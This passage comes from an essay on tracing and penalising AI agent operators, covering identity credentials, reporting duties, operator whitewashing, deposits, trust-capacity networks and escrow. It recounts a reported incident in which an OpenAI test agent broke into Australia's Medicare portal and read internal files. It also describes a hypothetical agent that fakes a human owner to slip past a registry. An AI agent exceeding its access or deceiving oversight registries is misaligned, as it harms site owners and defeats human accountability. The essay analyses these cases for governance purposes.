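4. Both sides keep logs in which the agent has signed each promise and delivery with the same key. If the agent steals, the log ties the theft to the credential, and the credential leads to the operator.

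Each step can fail separately. Suppose customers notice 80% of thefts, the issuer's records lead to a real operator 90% of the time, and a usable log survives 90% of the time. The chance of a successful trace is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, so the fine has to rise from $625 to $772. This assumes the failures are accidental. An operator who plans a theft will pick an issuer that checks nothing, and no fine will be large enough to deter them.

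Chan, Kolt and colleagues made an early case for such a scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, as every aircraft has. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, and people would know whom to investigate after an accident. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers would be most useful where a system moves money or contacts people, and hoped that large customers and platforms would demand them.

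Later designs focus on whom the agent acts for, a link known as principal binding. South, Marro and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), built on the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their scheme links three tokens, one that identifies the user, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token that records that the user has authorised the agent within stated limits. A shop that receives all three can tell who is behind the agent and whether it is authorised to make the purchase.

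*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks on the agent itself. The credential includes a digital fingerprint of the model, and a verifier compares the agent's behaviour over time with what that model should do, in case the operator has swapped in a different one. A further layer binds the agent's acts to a human, so that an owner can't later deny responsibility. The cryptography proves only that the owner's key signed the delegation. The design leaves identifying the owner to existing systems, including identifiers that people generate for themselves from a key. If an operator uses one of those, the credential only links the agent's identifier to another that is just as easy to create.

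Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that some system authorised it to act, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether whoever gave the authority had any right to. They propose an independent registry in which every agent is attached to one or more identified legal persons, with software that checks the relevant contracts and laws each time the agent acts. Organisations would admit only registered agents. The proposal is similar to the A-corp's public record of owners, but it doesn't require a new kind of company. Their open questions include testing the design in practice, and the limits they list include agents outside the registry.

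How much tracing a market needs depends on who runs it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, distinguish three settings. An organisation that runs every agent itself already knows the operator. Organisations that share a platform can agree on rules, including who vouches for whom. The open internet has no common authority, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity among the areas still missing standards that other controls depend on.

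### Rules in force and rules on paper

Standards bodies have started working on that gap. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on identity for humans and agents in July with the backing of 54 governments. The committee that writes the agency's security standards now has 25 agent projects, up from eight a year ago. In the United States, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked industry how to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. A finished standard could define how to authenticate an agent and what records it must leave, but governments would still have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

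Existing disclosure rules mostly require that people be told they are dealing with a machine. Since 2019, California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way. The EU's AI Act more broadly requires that people be able to know when they are talking to an AI system. Neither law requires that a cheated customer be told who runs the machine.

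The United Arab Emirates requires every federal AI agent to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning for audit, according to McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. But this covers agents that the state runs, whose operator is already known.

The other government measures are still plans. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would include cross-border incident reporting, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed it by 23 November. Australia was already preparing AI legislation when an incident strengthened the government's case for it. In that incident, the government learned what an agent had done from the company running the agent. The government intends to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

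### How Australia learned about the Medicare agent

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent, without the usual safeguards, by having it research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

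| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing "billions" of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
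| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw exists |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

OpenAI explained in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and the government called the impact minor.

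The operator therefore came forward with the evidence itself, as the agency had no credential to check and no suspicion to follow up. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI had looked for such cases only because its agents had attacked other companies in July. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

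The two sides disagree about what the agent did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it got around blocks after being repeatedly refused access. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an address that needed no login, so the agent may have only followed the site's own directions. At the time, neither side had released the agent's logs, which could help settle the matter. McMullen concludes that governments need signed records they hold themselves. She runs a company that sells such infrastructure, but her point holds regardless, since a victim who depends on the operator's log has only the operator's account of what happened.

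### If the operator had stayed silent

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia noticed nothing for 84 days and that the government's inquiry set out to discover why. The agency would probably never have known if OpenAI had said nothing. Even a victim that spots an intrusion may find only a network address in its records. An investigator can trace the address to a hosting company and then to a customer, but only if the companies involved keep records and answer requests. An operator can prevent this by renting machines under a false name.

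OpenAI also had reasons to speak that many operators lack. It keeps logs, has a reputation to protect, and had already admitted to other incidents. A hobbyist running a misbehaving agent may not keep logs.

No law required anyone to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that reporting is currently voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. OpenAI's framework for publishing such cases puts those that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out.

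On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another calls for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. Under the plans, a new regulator could impose large fines.

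A reporting duty has to make reporting an incident cost less than concealing it, which is difficult. Suppose an incident carries a $1 million fine and the authorities would discover 5% of unreported incidents. Concealment then costs $50,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. To make concealment cost as much through a penalty alone, the state would have to add $19 million to the fine, since 5% of $20 million is $1 million. If it cuts the fine to $200,000 for companies that report, an added penalty of $3 million is enough. But then a company that expects to report faces a fine of only $200,000 for the incident itself. Australia seems to have accepted that trade-off, because companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

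It also matters when the deadline starts. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email after recording the incident. A strict deadline would have shortened that delay, but not the eight weeks before it, when the company apparently didn't know about the incident. If the deadline runs only from when a company finds out, a company can avoid reporting by never reading its logs, so the law would also have to require companies to search them.

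Even a known operator may face no penalty. Australia's federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics doesn't expect OpenAI to face consequences. In California, knowing the operator has at least made a lawsuit possible. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The complaint covers several alleged cyberattacks, including a July attack on the software platform Hugging Face.

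### Trucking firms that come back under new names

An operator that the market has found and punished can still whitewash, as happens in the trucking and bus industries. American trucking and bus companies need a registration number from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which can order unsafe ones off the road. Some owners respond by registering the same trucks and drivers as a new company, which regulators call a chameleon carrier.

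The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to count chameleon carriers in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). It compared registration details on new applications, such as company names, addresses and phone numbers, with those of older carriers. It kept the matches in which the older carrier had a motive to hide, such as a record of safety violations. It found 759 new applicants with these "chameleon attributes" in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of the applicants with these attributes, 18% were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

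A match doesn't prove evasion, since a son may start an honest firm from his father's yard. The method also misses an owner who changed every detail. The crash figures still suggest that the matching detected a real difference, because the firms it picked out were three times as likely to crash. So customers could learn more about a firm's safety from its phone number than from a clean registration number.

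The agency was already investigating applicants for this kind of fraud, but only if they were bus companies or household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants in 2010. GAO recommended screening freight carriers by computer and investigating the riskiest matches. In 2012 Congress required applicants to disclose any carrier with which they had shared owners, managers, control or family ties in the previous three years. The FMCSA later built a tool to compare new applications with old records, and in 2025 it began verifying the identity of the people who apply.

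The reforms moved the check from the company to the people behind it, and included relatives because a spouse can easily sign the form. A registry of agent operators would need the same rule, but it would have less to match on. A trucking firm has trucks, a yard and licensed drivers, all expensive to replace, while an operator of agents can change its email address, wallet and web domain in an afternoon. Bank accounts, tax numbers and named directors change more slowly, so the registry should collect those to help identify returning operators.

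Matching would help in the running example even if it made errors. If a registry recognised seven out of ten returning operators and attached their old records to their new companies, forming a new company would let an operator escape its record only three times in ten. But a newcomer matched by mistake would get a stranger's record, so it needs a way to contest the match.

### When the operator cannot pay

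A court that has found the operator may still collect little. If the operator in the running example has only $200, the fine is worth $200 at most, and the expected loss from the theft is 0.8 × $200 = $160. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that judgment-proof people take too little care to prevent accidents, because they don't bear the full harm, and engage too much in risky activities. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover losses they would never have to pay.

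Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $10,000 of harm by mistake, and that a monitoring system costing $300 a year would cut the chance to 5%. The system prevents $500 of harm a year on average, so it is worth buying. An operator with $2,000 saves itself only 5% of $2,000, or $100, and won't buy it. The table shows which operators would, depending on their wealth:

| Rule | Has $2,000 | Has $4,000 | Has $8,000 |
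|---|---|---|---|
| Operator pays for all harm | No | No | Yes |
| Operator pays only if it skipped the monitoring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer checks for monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer can't check | No | No | No |
| Compulsory deposit of just over $6,000 | Shut out | Shut out | Yes |

The second rule, liability for negligence, gives poorer operators a reason to pay for monitoring because it frees them from liability altogether. An operator without monitoring loses an average of 10% of its wealth each year, which exceeds the $300 cost of monitoring once it has more than $3,000. If it must pay for all harm, monitoring only halves that loss, so it needs more than $6,000 before monitoring is worth the cost. Shavell reached the same general result. The negligence rule requires a judge who can tell whether the operator was careful,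 which is hard when the operator holds the logs.

Insurance works best when the insurer can see what the operator does. If an insurer charges $500 to operators that have a monitoring system and $1,000 to those that don't, every operator has a reason to spend $300 on the system. If the insurer can't tell which operators have one, it charges them all the same premium and nobody buys the system. Compulsory cover then makes matters worse, because an operator with $8,000 in assets would have been careful without insurance. The insurer could make operators bear the first part of each loss, but an operator with only $2,000 can't bear enough of it to have a reason to be careful. Insurers of AI agents would need signed logs at least as much as courts do.

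A deposit doesn't require anyone to watch the operator, and it keeps the money where the operator can't move it when a claim arrives. That matters even for the operator with $8,000. But the deposit excludes the two poorer operators, even if they would have been careful anyway.

The remaining option is to make owners pay what their company can't. If a company holding $2,000 belongs to someone with $50,000, owner liability moves the company past the right-hand column of the table. This works only if the owner's name is on record, and it would deter investors who have no say in how the company runs its agents. A court could limit the liability to owners who control the company.

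Insurance is less suited to deliberate theft than a deposit or owner liability. Insurers commonly refuse to cover intentional wrongdoing by the policyholder, and an insurer that did pay would protect the thief from the penalty. Insurance alone also doesn't stop whitewashing, because an insurer can mistake an old offender for a new customer. US law requires most interstate freight carriers to have at least $750,000 of cover, yet GAO found more than a thousand suspect applicants in a single year.

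### Agents with no one to find

When an operator runs a published model on a home computer, no provider has an account or log to give an investigator. Blycha and colleagues note that Anthropic's security researchers suggested in October that models may even be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

This matters less for trade than it seems. The credential is tied to the operator's key, not the model's weights, so an agent on a home computer can present one as easily as any other agent, and a customer can refuse to deal with it until it does. The problem is agents that don't need anyone's consent, such as one that breaks into a server. It wouldn't present a credential, and neither the Medicare portal nor most other websites would have required one.

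Stolen accounts cause the opposite problem. The credential is valid and the registry confirms it, but the signed log leads to an operator who wasn't responsible for what the agent did. Delegation tokens help a little. If the operator has authorised the agent only to buy office supplies until Friday, a thief who takes the agent's key can't use it to sell the company's data. Whoever accepts a transaction outside those limits should bear the loss, because they could have read the limits. For transactions within the limits, the usual rule for stolen keys applies, and the operator pays for whatever was signed with the key before reporting the theft.

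An agent is hardest to trace when no one holds its keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes "sovereign" agents that generate their keys inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. The person who launched such an agent can't extract its keys, inspect it or sign in its place. The agent earns money, pays for its own computing and runs until its money runs out. The Spore.fun project has run such agents since 2024. They have their own wallets and social media accounts, and they create successors.

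Ordinary agents can lose their operators too. An owner may die or lose the keys, or may be an online collective whose members have stopped taking part. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional technical standard dated 2035, which requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Once the registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir appears, the registry's verified humans elect someone to look after it.

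Hu and Fangting then attack their own rule. In one attack, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents. In the last, the agent complies fully with the standard. It buys personhood credentials on the grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names an invented person as its owner and heir. The registry then lists a verified human who does not exist. Hu and Fangting played both sides in conversation with language models, so this is a thought experiment and not evidence that an agent has tried it. Buying credentials and hiring people this way is realistic, though, given the payments people at Idena accepted for solving puzzles.

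Even an agent that now runs without an owner was launched by somebody, so a registry could ask for a name and a deposit before the launch, while there is still a person to ask. If a smart contract holds the deposit, a penalty can reach the agent after its owner is gone, because the agent needs money to keep running and the contract can work without anyone locating the owner. If somebody launches an agent without registering it, there is no name or deposit to use, and the market can protect itself only by refusing to do business with the agent.

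### The privacy objection

If every agent carries its operator's name, everyone it deals with learns who sent it. A person's agent may ask about an illness, look for a divorce lawyer or buy a banned book. Shops could pool the records, and a government could demand them. Because few agents steal, openly named credentials would expose far more people than they would help to punish.

Encrypting the operator's name addresses much of this. The customer learns that an issuer knows the operator, and the issuer reveals the name only after a judge or an agreed panel has ruled that the agent did wrong. McMullen argues for the same principle more generally, since most decisions need one fact, such as that someone has authorised this agent to spend $50, and the agent can prove it without sharing the rest of the record.

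The issuer still has the list of names, which someone can steal, and a government can order the issuer to decrypt names that no panel has ruled on. Splitting the decryption key between two organisations in different countries would make both harder, but it would also slow down honest investigations. Nobody will go to court over a $10 job, so in small disputes an encrypted name deters misconduct about as little as no name at all, unless the market has a cheap panel of its own.

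Supporters of identification can reply that anonymity also harms innocent people. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Better identity checks would have spared Americans, but they would also have made it easier to shut out foreigners and to issue another such order.

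A market could avoid much of the dispute by letting operators choose. In the running example, an operator who posts a $625 deposit can remain anonymous, because the market no longer needs to find it. One who would rather not post the deposit can register a name and accept liability. This is fair to operators who can raise $625, but one who can't, and who has good reason to stay anonymous, would have to reveal its name or give up the work. The market would have to require a name where no affordable deposit could cover the possible harm, such as damage by an uncontrolled agent in a hospital's systems.

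## Limiting losses where penalties cannot reach the offender

Some agents have no credential, deposit or traceable operator, so they can lose only their accounts by cheating. If the market can't increase that loss, it has to reduce the gain, G, by limiting how much these agents can take.

In the running example, an established account has no reason to steal as long as it can never take more than $240 in total from its open jobs. A new account can lose only the 5-cent registration fee, so with an 80% chance of detection its safe limit is 4 cents. No useful job puts so little at risk, so the operator of a market that admits new accounts has to accept some theft and decide how much.

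### Why limits per account fail

In *Bazaar*, Post, Shah and Mislove cite an eBay user who created 260 accounts, invented good feedback for them and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. That is about $2,760 an account on average, so a $5,000 limit on each account might have made no difference.

Agents make this easier. Suppose the market gives each new account access to $10, enough for one job paid in advance. An operator can register 1,000 accounts for $50 and take $10,000 in an evening. The $240 limit on established accounts also fails if accounts are cheap to establish. If an operator's copies can do the 30 unpaid jobs for $30 an account, the operator can steal $240 through each of 20 accounts, which brings in $4,800 and costs $480 on average.

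The market could cap the total amount at risk with all new accounts, say at $1,000. But one operator could use up the whole allowance with fake jobs between its own accounts, leaving honest newcomers with no work. A cap on what each customer pays to strangers protects that customer, but a thousand customers who risk $10 each can still lose $10,000. The market needs to limit the total that honest customers have at risk with any group of accounts that might be working together, without knowing which accounts those are.

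### Trust with a fixed capacity

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed for markets without a central operator, does this with a network of links between agents. A link from a buyer to a seller has a capacity, which is the amount of money that the buyer's good experience of the seller can support. Buyers can also rely on one another's links, so someone who has never dealt with a seller can still pay it if a chain of links leads there. A payment has three steps:

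1. The buyer's software looks for routes through the network to the seller. It can divide the payment among several routes, but each route can have only so many links.
2. A smart contract checks that every link on those routes has enough free capacity. If so, it pays the seller and reserves the amount on each link, so that no other payment can use the same capacity. Otherwise it refuses the payment.
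3. The buyer reports on the work. After a good report, the contract frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. After a neutral report, or none by the deadline, it only frees the capacity. After a bad report, it removes the reserved capacity for good.

The seller gets the money at once, and a cheated buyer doesn't get it back. The capacity only limits how much a seller can take before the contract stops paying it.

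In a small example, A and C are honest agents, and B is a dishonest one that also runs four fake identities. Two links lead from the honest agents into B's group, each with a capacity of 10. B can raise the links among its own identities to 1,000, but a payment from A or C to any of them must first use capacity on one of the two outside links. The honest agents can therefore never have more than 20 at risk with the whole group at once, even if B has 10,000 identities. If B steals the full 20 and its victims report it, both links are used up. B can't get around this by returning under a new name, because no honest agent has a link to that name. The rule therefore works against both Sybil attacks and whitewashing, without the contract having to work out which accounts are B's.

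Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding up to 10,000 fake identities to artificial networks and to a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Under two simple rules that let a seller receive more as it gains good reviews, 10,000 identities could take 10,000 times as much as one. Under AgentValve, the total they could take didn't change. Since the limit follows from a proof, the test mainly confirms that the software applies it correctly.

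A payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in transaction fees, roughly three times as much as a plain transfer. Such payments may be common, because 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data repeated an earlier pairing of payer and payee. At the same prices, a payment split over eight separate routes of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.35.

The larger drawback is that a sparse network blocks many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 payments of up to about $12 on the Ethereum network. No route could carry the amount for 44 of them, and only 50 went through when routes were limited to ten links. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, all of them went through. A young market would therefore lose the most trade, because strangers are most common there.

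### Where the first links come from

AgentValve starts with a few trusted nodes, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest, and gives them links of fixed capacity. A new seller pays a nonrefundable entry fee and receives a link of the same value from a trusted node, if that node still has budget for newcomers. A seller that pays $10 to join and then steals $10 therefore gains nothing.

That holds only if victims notice in time. If one theft in five goes unreported, the contract frees that capacity at the deadline and the thief can use it again, so a $10 fee allows $12.50 of theft on average. The fee would have to be $1.25 per dollar of capacity to make up for this, the same ratio as for a deposit that ignores re-entry loss. A victim who is fooled into leaving a good report makes things worse, because the thief gains a new link. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies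 to one moment and that losses can add up over time. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

The trusted nodes are a weak point. A new buyer has no links, so its first payment goes through a trusted node and doesn't need a link. If that node were dishonest, it could pay its own fake accounts in a circle, leave good reports to build up the links, and steer new buyers' first payments to those accounts. Everyone also has to accept the choice of trusted nodes, even though the market claims to have no central authority.

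Dishonest buyers can also destroy capacity on honest agents' links by leaving false bad reports. They first have to buy from honest sellers, since only a paid job with a good report creates a link from the buyer into the honest part of the network. If routes can have at most ten links, each dollar spent this way can destroy up to nine dollars of honest capacity. The buyer also gets the service it paid for, so the attack's net cost may be much less than the buyer paid. A buyer can also block capacity without leaving a report, by letting each reservation run until the deadline and then making another.

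### Bazaar and eBay

AgentValve adapts Bazaar, which Post and colleagues proposed in 2011 for sites like eBay. Bazaar also puts capacity on hold during a sale and removes it after bad feedback, but it relies on the site's operator, who can see every transaction. A newcomer can start either by getting links from friends, who lose some of their own capacity if the newcomer cheats, or by leaving a refundable deposit with the operator.

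Bazaar's links run in both directions, so a thief could earn trust as a seller just by buying things. AgentValve prevents this because a good report adds a link only from the buyer to the seller.

Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering almost 9 million purchases. Among users with at least five transactions, Bazaar would have wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of good sales, depending on the category. It would also have flagged £164,792 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total value of such sales. The other 64% would have gone through because the sellers had made enough good sales. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback were probably disappointed rather than defrauded.

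Both systems cap what a thief can take, but they don't make theft unprofitable. Suppose an agent does 50 jobs at $10 each and every customer is satisfied. It now has $500 of capacity, so it can take payment for 50 more jobs, deliver nothing, and rejoin for a $10 fee. It has doubled its income for the same amount of work. Post and colleagues argue that having to do honest business first makes fraud much less attractive. That is true of someone who would otherwise buy fake reviews, but less true of an agent that can do the honest work cheaply and gets full pay for it.

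Both systems also count only the payment for the job. In the running example, an agent hired for a $10 job can steal $500, but AgentValve would reserve only $10. The customer would have to send the $500 through the contract as well for the limit to cover it.

### Escrow, stages and checks before payment

A customer can also limit G by holding money back. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for agent escrow. The customer locks the payment in a contract, and the agent submits a reference to the finished work. An evaluator, whom the customer names at the start, either releases the money to the agent or returns it to the customer. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

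Escrow protects the customer from an agent that takes the money and disappears, and shows the agent that the money exists. But it depends on an honest evaluator. A customer who acts as evaluator can reject good work and still keep it. Contributors to the online discussion of the *ERC-8183* proposal warned that the agent and the evaluator could be one party with two addresses, in which case the contract pays out normally and the customer gets nothing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, adds that an operator could bribe evaluators or fill the evaluator pool with its own. Human escrow services avoid some of these problems but cost too much for small jobs. The service eBay recommended when Post and colleagues wrote charged at least $22.

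Escrow protects only the fee for a job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates jobs like writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee, from jobs like exchanging currency, where the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. In one of the worked examples in ERC-8183, a customer's capital goes straight to an agent that is supposed to convert it. If the agent never returns the converted money, the customer recovers the fee, but the example has no step that recovers the capital.

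Hua and colleagues propose filling this gap with an underwriter, who promises to repay the customer in return for a premium and may ask the agent for collateral. In their illustration, an agent charges $2 to convert $10, the customer pays a 20-cent premium, and the agent puts up $1. On those terms, a thief with a disposable name would gain by forfeiting $1 to keep $10. An underwriter who can't find the operator would need collateral close to the full $10, so the arrangement doesn't help an unknown agent without a deposit.

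Paying in stages reduces the sum at risk without a deposit or an underwriter. The customer pays part of the money and checks the result before paying the next part. In the running example, dividing the $500 into three stages puts $167 at risk at a time, which is below the $240 limit for an established account. With a new account, the customer might prefer 50 stages of $10, but if each stage cost 21 cents in fees, the fees would total $10.50, more than the agent earns for the job. The work must also be divisible into parts that the customer can check separately, so stages suit currency exchange better than a single purchase. The ERC-8183 draft provides for one payment per job, and a contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion has suggested adding linked jobs in two phases.

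The table shows what each side could take in the running example:

| Arrangement | The agent could take | The customer could take |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The $10 fee and the $500 | Nothing |
| Fee in escrow | The $500 | The work, if the customer controls the evaluator |
| Payment after checking, no escrow | The $500 | The work, by not paying |
| Fee in escrow, $500 in three stages | $167 | The work, if the customer controls the evaluator |

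Checking work before payment is safest when a program can do it. *TessPay* (2026) notes that buyers now usually pay before the agent does the task, and proposes a payment system that checks the work first. Under ERC-8183, the evaluator can be a smart contract that verifies a mathematical proof of the result, which leaves nobody to bribe. But a check can only compare the work with the request. *RAILS* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that decides a $40,000 part meets the specification and releases the money. Even if the seller is honest, the payment is valid and the part is exactly as ordered, the customer can still lose because its own agent ordered the wrong thing.

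### Harms that no refund covers

Customers also give agents passwords, program code and private data, and Hua and colleagues point out that the possible loss is then hard to bound in advance. If the agent in the running example copies a customer list, escrow can return the $10 fee but can't make the list secret again, and the agent can sell it many times. Some damage appears only after the customer has approved the work. A coding agent's small mistake may cause an outage months later, after the escrow has paid out.

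Customers can reduce these losses by restricting what an agent can access. They can remove names from a document before an agent translates it, or give a coding agent a copy of the program and review its changes before using them. They can also issue a password that expires after one task, which limits what a thief can do with it later. These steps don't require knowing anything about the agent, but they do restrict the work it can do, since an agent can't write to a company's clients if it can't see the client list.

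Nobody in the deal has a reason to limit harm to people outside it. A customer who hires an agent to send a million junk emails may be happy with the result, release the escrow and, under AgentValve, leave a good report that lets the agent handle larger sums. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal wasn't selling anything, so a limit on payments wouldn't have restrained it.

People who run such sites have to set their own limits, and they face the same problem of one operator running many agents. If a website allows each unidentified visitor 100 requests a day, an operator with 1,000 agents can make 100,000. A cap on all unidentified visitors together would prevent this, but one operator could then use up the cap and lock out the other unidentified visitors.
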